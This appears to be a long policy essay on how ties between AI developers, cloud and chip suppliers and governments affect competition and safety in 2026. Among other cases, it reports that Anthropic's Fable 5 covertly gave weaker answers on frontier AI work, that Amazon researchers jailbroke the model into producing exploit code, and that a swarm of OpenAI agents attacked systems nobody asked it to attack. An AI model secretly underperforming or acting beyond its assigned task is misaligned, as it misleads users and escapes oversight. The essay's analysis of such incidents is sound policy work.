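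### How Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their ties

Microsoft could have obstructed OpenAI in 2026 but settled instead. As OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, it considered legal action when OpenAI made a $50 billion arrangement with Amazon. In April, it gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). OpenAI can now sell through any cloud but must launch its products on Microsoft's first.

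Microsoft kept its stake and will receive 20% of OpenAI's product revenue until 2030, up to a cap. It gets this share even when customers buy through Amazon or Google. Blocking the Amazon arrangement would therefore have cost Microsoft some income, which is how ownership and shared revenue could encourage restraint. The cap weakens this incentive, because once OpenAI's payments reach it, further sales benefit Microsoft only by raising the value of its stake.

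The two companies also dropped a clause that would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence. A person familiar with Microsoft's thinking said the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Removing the clause lowers q in the earlier inequality, the chance that the relationship ends whatever Microsoft does, so the relationship is worth more to Microsoft.

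Under the same agreement, OpenAI is ending the transfer of its frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to sell the products. The two companies protected their shared income while limiting what each could learn from the other or impose on it. The settlement is the clearest example among AI companies of a supplier giving up power over a rival, although Microsoft may also have feared losing in court.

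No study has measured whether AI developers compete less hard with rivals that they supply or partly own. Cen and colleagues' map shows which companies have ties but not how those ties affect their behavior. A researcher could compare how late Google delivers promised chips to Anthropic with how late it delivers them to customers that don't sell competing models. They could also test whether Google gives smaller Gemini discounts to customers who would otherwise buy Claude through Google's cloud than to those who would buy it elsewhere. Both tests would require contract data that the companies keep secret.

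### Separate suppliers as a brake on AI

In AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that slowing AI development would be easiest if companies merged or cooperated with their competitors but not with their suppliers and customers. With fewer competitors, a cautious developer would have less reason to fear being overtaken.

Heninger imagines an industry with one company at each of five stages: making chips, making operating systems, collecting data, training base models and adapting those models. Any of the five could become worried and slow the others down, because they couldn't turn to a competing supplier. He doubts that one company could stop progress completely, since there are several ways to improve AI. But only one of the five would have to be cautious to slow progress, whereas if a single company controlled every stage, safety would depend on that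 company alone.

The actual industry is far from this. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models, so it could keep going if outside suppliers of cloud services or models became cautious, though it still needs TSMC. Anthropic and OpenAI are more dependent, but they have several cloud providers to choose from, and each new one makes it harder for any single provider to slow them down, whether out of hostility or caution.

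A supplier with competing models might also use safety concerns as an excuse to hold back a rival. If Google refused to supply Anthropic with chips and said that Claude was unsafe, outsiders would have reason to suspect that it wanted to sell more Gemini. The chip maker in Heninger's imagined industry would have no models of its own to promote, so its warning would be easier to believe. TSMC and ASML come closest to that position today.

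### Why competition authorities object

Heninger notes that competition law tends to reflect the opposite view to his. It usually allows mergers between suppliers and customers and is stricter about mergers between competitors, because competition normally brings lower prices and faster progress. Regulators worry about the arrangements between AI developers and cloud companies because these have features of both kinds of merger.

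Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could shut out newcomers. If cloud companies give scarce chips to developers they partly own, a start-up without such a backer may not get enough to train a competitive model. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), US Federal Trade Commission staff warned that the partnerships could affect access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it costlier for developers to change providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that others can't get.

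That information could also help rivals avoid competing. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" on their platforms. Google can therefore see some of what Claude's customers pay before it sets prices for Gemini. It could use this to undercut Claude, but it has less reason to because it owns part of Anthropic.

Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the Commission's chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга* (2026) summarizes Lee Hepner's analysis of the filing. He thinks such ties can weaken price competition, but he doesn't treat the investments as proof that the companies deliberately avoid competing. The UK's competition authority decided in 2024 that neither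 Google's nor Amazon's partnership with Anthropic qualified for a full merger investigation.

Regulators who want to break these ties face a trade-off, because a supplier that earns income from a rival has a reason to keep prices high but also a reason not to cut the rival off. In the invented example with scarce capacity, a supplier forced to sell its 14% stake would lose nothing by cutting the rival off. A rule requiring cloud companies to offer rivals the same terms and delivery times as other customers would protect developers without relying on shared profits, but someone would have to check who actually gets the chips first.

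## Do shared data and model components restrain developers?

A cloud company that cuts off a rival can rent those chips to someone else. A developer can't take back a published model in the same way, because everyone who downloaded it can keep using and copying it. The same is true of training data once a contractor has delivered it. If a developer instead runs the model on its own computers, customers receive only the model's answers, and the developer can cut them off at any time.

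Selling those answers carries another risk. Owning a chip teaches a customer very little about how to make one, but a customer can train its own model on the answers of the model it rents, which is called distillation. The supplier may therefore be helping the customer to do without it. Selling to such a customer makes sense only if:

m > h·B

Here m is the supplier's yearly profit from the customer, h is how much the sales raise the yearly chance that the customer builds a good substitute, and B is what the supplier would lose if that happened. If m is 10 and B is 100, the supplier should keep selling as long as h is below 10 percentage points. If the customer could learn just as much from another company's model, h is close to zero, and refusing to sell would cost the supplier 10 a year while barely reducing the chance of a substitute.

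In the tariff and hostage models, trade gives both sides a reason to keep trading. Distillation can weaken that reason over time, probably faster for the best AI models, because a rival has more to learn from them.

### Open weights

Cursor, an American coding tool, offers other companies' models as well as its own. Less than 15 hours after it released one of its own, Composer 2, a developer discovered that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, according to the blog undrcls. Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed that it had used an open base, and said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2. Moonshot congratulated Cursor. If Moonshot had objected, it might have had a legal claim under the licence, but it couldn't have switched the model off.

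Governments build on foreign weights too. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, both use Alibaba's Qwen. They also found that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of use on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can change models with each request, so they may be quicker than most to try a cheap one.

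This popularity gives Alibaba and Moonshot little reason for restraint. Downloads bring them no direct income, so Alibaba would lose almost nothing if Singapore dropped Qwen. The supplier may gain influence instead. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, for example, stresses American leadership in open models that could become global standards, as Brackett (2026) notes in *Supply chain*. But Singapore has no payment to withhold and Alibaba can't take back the version Singapore already has, so each can only affect what happens with later versions.

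Export rules have made the same distinction between published and unpublished technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights for the first time, but only for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Woodward and Rogoyski). The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect.

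In October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The draft would restrict companies that deploy controlled models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. This makes sense if Beijing mainly wants to control transfers it can't reverse, since it could still stop a hosted service later. A licence requirement for new releases would also give it some say over which new versions of Qwen or Kimi foreign users get.

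Exempting what people can already copy has a precedent. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but researchers published the methods and programmers spread them in open-source software. The government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski think open weights raise the same problem. The comparison fits today's models better than future ones, because mathematicians could keep publishing encryption methods cheaply, while training the next Kimi model takes a company with a lot of chips.

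### Distillation and paid access

Developers that sell access to their models can refuse to serve rivals, and several times they have. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding tool, with less than five days' notice while OpenAI was trying to buy it, according to the newsletter The State of AI. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access later that summer, and in January 2026 it cut off engineers at xAI.

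These cases fit the inequality, because a coding tool sends a lot of useful work through the model, and a rival that owns the tool could learn from the answers. They also fit simpler motives, such as denying a competitor a good product. Distillation and ordinary use both consist of questions and answers, so few suppliers can tell them apart with much confidence. A supplier that fears copying may therefore refuse a rival that never intended to copy anything.

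The best-documented dispute is between OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI says in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that Elon Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The State of AI describes the violation as distillation. OpenAI adds that xAI's terms are similar to its own, so xAI presumably wouldn't want its customers to do the same.

A supplier can also refuse a particular kind of work while continuing to serve the customer. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weaker answers to people who asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building systems to train large models, and didn't tell them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said it wanted to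 avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. After researchers protested, it made the restriction visible but kept it. Restricting 0.03% of traffic put very little income at risk, and the conditional view expects interdependence to allow limited measures like this.

### Cursor after SpaceX bought it

SpaceX, which owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Cursor's most important suppliers now competed with its owner, and each had to decide whether to keep supplying Cursor.

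On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, using a clause that let it cancel after a change of ownership. Cursor also wouldn't get OpenAI's next model, Astra. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms because of how Musk's companies had behaved before. The decision posed little threat to Cursor, because OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its traffic, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, and Cursor and SpaceX had already released Grok 4.5 together in July. The Next Web (2026) therefore thought OpenAI had little leverage. The research firm IDC (2026) expected the decision to make Cursor more dependent on Anthropic and put more pressure on SpaceX to improve its own coding models.

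Anthropic stayed and promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, the opposite of what it did to Windsurf a year earlier. Claude already handled a large share of Cursor's traffic, so Anthropic had more to lose than OpenAI, and it could hope to win the customers OpenAI was giving up. Anthropic also rents a huge number of chips from SpaceX, which would have given SpaceX an obvious way to retaliate if Anthropic had left Cursor. There is no direct evidence that this risk influenced Anthropic, but this is the clearest case of a developer continuing to supply a rival that also supplies it.

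OpenAI never carried out its planned cut-off. On 12 November it temporarily extended Cursor's access, and models from Anthropic and Google were still available when SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of the month, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement that includes Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement sets stronger limits on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that OpenAI has improved its safeguards.

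In the inequality, such limits lower h, the chance that sales help the customer build a substitute. OpenAI could then sell to a rival it still distrusted. But the companies didn't publish the financial terms, and OpenAI may just have wanted the business. Coding tools can send many users to whichever model they recommend, and Palazzolo's *The Power of Defaults* describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google court the companies that make these tools. Whatever OpenAI's motive, Cursor users kept access to all the existing rival models, though they had to wait for OpenAI's newest ones.

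### Data contractors and customers' data

Developers pay contractors to write examples, label data and grade a model's answers. A contractor can't take back work it has delivered, so it has little power to hurt a developer by leaving. But the tasks a developer orders show the contractor which skills the developer is trying to improve.

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which was working for several of Meta's rivals, for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive. Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay it about $200 million that year. Within days Google was preparing to leave, according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). OpenAI also stopped working with Scale, but said it had begun to do so before the deal.

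Google could leave Scale because other contractors do similar work. In the network that Cen and colleagues mapped, data was the least concentrated part they measured. Contractors have fewer customers to choose from. The growth of Mercor, another contractor, relies on the biggest AI companies, according to a headline in The Information that ran beside Palazzolo's article. Contractors therefore have a strong reason to stay neutral among their customers, but this doesn't make those customers show one another more restraint. Meta's stake in Scale drove Meta's rivals away, which is the opposite of the effect a cloud company's stake in a developer might have.

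Customers of hosted models also worry about their data. Nvidia, Palantir and the consultancy Booz Allen have restricted their use of Anthropic over such fears, according to a headline in The Information beside Weinberg's *AI’s ‘Pacing’ Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*. Nvidia did so although it invests in Anthropic and supplies it.

One possible reason is that Anthropic began keeping data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts said it would keep none (Axios, *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*, 2026). Anthropic says it needs the data to study attempts to get around the models' safeguards, and admits that it has lost goodwill over the policy. In one test, Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much.

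A supplier that wants to catch misuse has to monitor its customers. This monitoring is a milder, commercial form of the information gathering in weaponised interdependence. Customers that compete with the supplier, or have secrets to keep, respond by using it less.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, went to selected organisations that defend important software. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

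On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using both models. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

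Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States had never before enforced export controls against access to a running model. The government had generally not counted foreigners' use of American software over the internet as an export. In November it took a similar step with chips by restricting Chinese companies from renting them abroad.

Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order denied foreign attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders can check its claim about Kimi because anyone can download the model. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible motive, which rests on a single source. Officials may have feared that a group linked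 to China had got into Mythos and might distil it.

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for research. Some of this continued work the two had done together for almost two years.

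Shared interests did not prevent the order, but the losses it caused may have led the government to lift it sooner. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* predicted that access would return, partly because the order also shut out foreign staff, without whom American labs could hardly develop models. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, though some of them will be US citizens. The government exempted Anthropic's foreign employees on 26 June, before it restored access for foreign customers. This sequence suggests that the government was more concerned about the damage at home, but the new filter and Anthropic's promises could also explain why the controls ended.

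### How users and governments responded

Some businesses had built the two models into their daily work, which stopped mid-task. The immediate damage was probably modest because, as AI Frontiers pointed out at the time, other models could handle most of the work. The bigger effect was on trust, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that open models became more attractive because no country can suddenly ban their use.

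Competitors saw the order as an opportunity. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen a day later, and Japan's Sakana promised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to Washington, which can be true only of the timing and advertising, because training a large model takes longer than a day or two. Palantir advised its customers to use open-weight models that they control, which is better evidence because Palantir is an American defence contractor with no Chinese model to sell.

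Governments reacted within days. At the G7 summit in France, President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", urged Trump not to keep the best AI for the United States, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, according to Newsday (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he also discussed with other leaders and AI executives how so-called trusted partners might get access. More than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter against the restrictions.

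The European Commission said the episode proved that Europe needed more independence in technology. But it had presented its plans for that earlier in June, before the order. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that European governments were far from agreeing on how much to spend. Meanwhile, they moved closer to Washington. In late June the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and the Commission was soon negotiating for access to Mythos, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports. The US Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

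A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian developer, thinks governments will work with the American system where possible and "build around what we can't". The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* expects something similar in Europe, with home-grown systems for national security data and American ones for business. The search for substitutes that the coercion view predicted began quickly, but so far it consists mostly of plans. The countries Washington cut off are still dependent enough that they asked to be let back in.

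### Shared protocols, tests and warnings

Some kinds of sharing help each participant without excluding anyone. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, is a standard way to connect AI models to other software and data. If a company connects its database once, models from several developers can use it. Grok Build can import a user's protocol connections and settings from Anthropic's Claude Code and resume work the user began there or in OpenAI's Codex, according to ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026).

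A shared protocol is plainly good for users, but it makes suppliers easier to leave, not more dependent on one another. A developer that cuts off a tool does less harm when the tool's users can take their settings elsewhere, so the threat of a cutoff is less of a deterrent.

Joint testing gives companies more to lose. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, while Anthropic was cutting off OpenAI's commercial access. Commercial rivalry evidently did not prevent the testing. Each company learned about weaknesses that its own staff had missed or might have played down, and both could benefit without either falling behind.

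The Amazon report may still make developers less willing to give rivals early access, or lead them to ask for an agreement on who is told about problems first. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and its finding led to an order that took Anthropic's best products off the market, though nothing suggests that Amazon wanted this.

Anthropic responded by proposing common rules. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale to rate the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The scale would consider how much a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes and how easily others could find it. A government that used such a scale would have less reason to treat a minor finding as an emergency, which would help every developer.

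Warnings about new attacks have similar benefits, but each company would like the others to do the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four companies each find one jailbreak a month. A company that reports its jailbreak loses 1 unit in staff time and embarrassment, and each of the other three gains 2. If everyone reports, each company gains 6 from the others' warnings and loses 1 by reporting its own, for a net gain of 5. A company that stays silent while the others report gains 6. The exchange will last only if the others notice the silence and stop sharing with that company. The threat of exclusion may therefore be what keeps companies reporting, even though the benefit of a warning doesn't depend on excluding anyone.

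This cooperation also does not extend to every country. According to the German Marshall Fund, the executives at the G7 lunch called for a US-led international coalition on AI safety, with chip controls to keep adversaries out.

### What a break would cost

What a user loses from a break depends on how much it can keep and how quickly that becomes outdated. If V is the yearly value of an up-to-date model, k is the share of that value the user keeps on the day of the break, and d is the rate at which the remaining model falls behind, the yearly loss after t years is:

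loss = V × (1 − k·e^(−d·t))

With V at 10 and d at 0.5, both invented, the loss develops as follows if the user finds no new supplier.

| Situation | At once | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, no fallback (k = 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hosted model, with an open model as fallback (k = 0.6) | 4.0 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Downloaded open weights (k = 1) | 0 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 7.8 |

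Open weights delay most of the loss from being cut off from new releases, because developers can keep using the models they already have. A Qwen user would have time to find another model before the old one became a handicap. A threat to withhold new releases is therefore weak if the harm would take two years and substitutes are likely to appear within one. The loss comes sooner if models improve faster.

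For restraint on both sides, the supplier has to lose something too.

| What they share | What the user keeps | What stops | What the supplier loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Answers it has saved | Access, updates and support | Fees |
| Open weights | The downloaded version | New versions | Influence, but little direct income |
| Contractors' data | Data already delivered | New data made to order | Fees, often from a few large customers |
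| Protocol | The published standard | Joint work on later versions | Some compatibility |
| Warnings about attacks | Past warnings | New warnings | Warnings it would have received in return |

Developers have the most to lose from ending a relationship when one hosts a model for the other, because the customer needs the service every day and the supplier earns from it every day. They have more to lose if the customer also depends on the supplier's engineers to keep its systems working. Exchanging warnings also gives each side something to lose, though probably much less. Once weights or data have changed hands, ending the relationship takes almost nothing from either side, so only the prospect of updates or new orders can restrain them.

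A customer of a hosted model can make the two sides' dependence on each other more even by keeping an open model ready as a replacement. In the example, if the supplier cut off access, the customer's immediate loss would then be 4 instead of 10, while the supplier would still lose all its fees. The supplier therefore has less to gain from threatening a cutoff.

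## Does restraint over supplies lead to a slower or safer pace of development?

Suppliers of chips and computing power earn more when AI developers build faster. If the leading developers agreed to train fewer large models, Nvidia, which sells to most of them, would lose sales, and Google and Amazon would lose some of the growth they expect from Anthropic. Google and Amazon show restraint over supplies when they serve rivals they could cut off, but they also give more developers the means to race.

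Long contracts can make a slower pace more expensive. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX roughly $3.1 billion a month for rented chips, so leaving them idle for six weeks would waste more than $4 billion. Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers instead, but only if there were enough extra demand for Claude.

A reliable supply could also remove a reason to hurry, because a developer that expects to lose its chips next year may rush to train its next model. Whether secure supplies make development safer therefore depends on how developers use the chips.

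### How the price of chips affects safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that compete for a single prize. Each developer decides how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between improving its model's performance and making it safe. All of them choose at the same time and know each other's abilities. For each developer:

performance: p = B·Xₚ^β

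safety: s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

payoff: u = σ·q − (1 − σ)·d − r·(Xₚ + Xₛ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Xₚ, Xₛ | Computing power the developer uses for performance and for safety |
| A, B | How productive the developer is at safety and performance work |
| β, α | How quickly performance and safety improve with more computing power |
| θ | How much harder safety becomes as performance improves |
| s | Odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster (s = 9 means a 90% chance) |
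| σ | Chance that no developer causes a disaster |
| q | Chance of winning the prize, equal to the developer's share of total performance |
| d | What the developer loses in a disaster, when the prize is worth 1 |
| r | Price of computing power |

When the developers are identical, a higher price makes disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. If every developer responds to a higher price by halving both kinds of work, the odds of safety change by a factor of (1/2)^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, the odds improve by 41%, because the weaker models are much easier to make safe. When θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16%, because the loss of safety work outweighs the benefit of weaker models.

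Developers also change how they divide their computing power. The next table shows the solutions to the equations for two developers when the price doubles, using invented values (d is 0.5, and the chance of no disaster starts at 81%).

| Effect of doubling the price | θ = 2 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety | Falls 53% | Falls 46% |
| Computing power for performance | Falls 36% | Falls 53% |
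| Chance of no disaster | Rises from 81% to 82% | Falls from 81% to 79% |

When θ is 2, developers cut safety work more than performance work, yet disaster becomes slightly less likely. A developer's safety budget can therefore be a poor guide to how safe its models are. The changes in risk are small given how much the price changes.

Trade that keeps chips cheap and plentiful has the opposite effect of a price increase. It increases the risk if safety gets much harder as models improve, which Jensen and colleagues think is probably the more likely case. But they also cite research in which models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew. If that holds generally, cheap chips could make AI safer.

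A supplier could also charge developers different prices. In the model, a large enough discount for one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small discount can make disaster more likely. Even favouring a careful developer can increase the risk. It reliably reduces the risk only if the rival thinks safety is far easier than the careful developer does, and if only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

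In the model, the supplier sets prices to promote safety, whereas Nvidia sets them to make money. The model also assumes that the prize is worth the same whenever someone wins it, and that developers can't enter or leave the race. If winning sooner is valuable in itself, a developer with a huge discount might still hurry after its competitors fell behind. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving many numerical cases, since the equations were too complex for general proofs.

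### Racing for a prize while sharing the danger

Developers may race even if they all fear the same disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company would destroy what all three have at stake.

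In the main scenario, racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited the share of computing power that each could spend on research to the level that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%.

Each company goes too fast partly because it ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two, and partly because it wants to beat them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing only the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance is 25%, it closes 69%. Removing the contest has less effect if companies already take account of the danger to everyone. When its effect is averaged over removing it first and removing it second, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case.

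The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and aren't forecasts. Because Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, the model can't show that real companies race for this reason.

Trade in chips does little to weaken such a contest, since Anthropic wants to get ahead of Google whichever of them owns the data centre. Shared ownership could weaken it slightly. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the winner's shareholders. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so it gets 13.4 if Anthropic wins, and beating Anthropic is worth 86.6 to Google instead of 100. But the stake gives Google no reason to slow down if its closest competitor is OpenAI, and it doesn't reduce what Anthropic gains by beating Google.

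Sharing research would have a much larger effect. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish all their findings slow down to the pace of the common rule, because nobody can get ahead and each company's research increases the danger from its own models too. Real developers, however, publish late, keep a lot secret and try to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation. Foreign competitors can also use whatever they publish.

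### Calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI was helping to build its successors so effectively that progress might outrun people's ability to control it. Second, over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

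He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's so that they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

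Parrack (2026) records in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for a slower pace. OpenAI then promised to admit evaluators too. By late October it had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, and safety problems had forced it to pause work and cancel a release. It therefore had practical reasons to slow down, unrelated to who supplied its chips.

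The evaluators have had less access than the companies promised, which thezvi attributes partly to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. Outside checks are useful because the companies are rivals, but that rivalry also makes the checks harder to carry out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

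Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said the extra time had helped it fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

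These are real disadvantages for a company that had just gone public, and Anthropic accepted them without an agreement with its competitors. But 14 days is much less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If a developer produced a better model every three months and did no other work during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 15%, and a 75-day wait by about 80%. The real effect would be smaller because the previous model can keep helping with research during the wait.

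Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced the wait, also proposes laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits. He argues that these laws are needed because self-improving AI is dangerous and voluntary rules are weak. In both essays he treats commercial competition as a source of risk. He also hopes that companies will copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. Competition could encourage safety in this way without any trade between rivals.

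### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The leaders of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

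IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that each company that signed will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check these controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. The companies will also meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord sets no penalties, and Trump called it "morally" binding.

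It also sets no limit on speed, so Gan doubts that it will slow anyone down. A company still gains as much from getting ahead, even if an auditor checks its work. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The common rule on research lowers it far more.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, Trump presented AI as a contest with China with a winner and a loser. According to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, Amodei and Altman had wanted the government to set rules, while Trump preferred a light touch. A voluntary accord is roughly what one would expect from that disagreement.

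Nvidia is the only signatory that mainly supplies the others. The accord's four layers of controls don't include a condition that chip suppliers favour developers that pass their audits, so Nvidia can sign and still sell as many chips as before. Its signature might matter if the accord included such a condition.

### The US–China hotline

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed this to Vice Premier He Lifeng shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. Both governments then announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House said the two leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, but ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation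 On AI* (2026) reports that China's statement still used "AI".

More important details are missing. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

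Neither the US nor the Chinese government promised to slow AI development. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He later told reporters that a slower pace would weaken America's advantage over China, and that he would rather not work more closely with China while the United States was so far ahead. Xi said that the two countries could cooperate much more and that people must stay in control of AI, but his statement doesn't require Chinese developers to train less.

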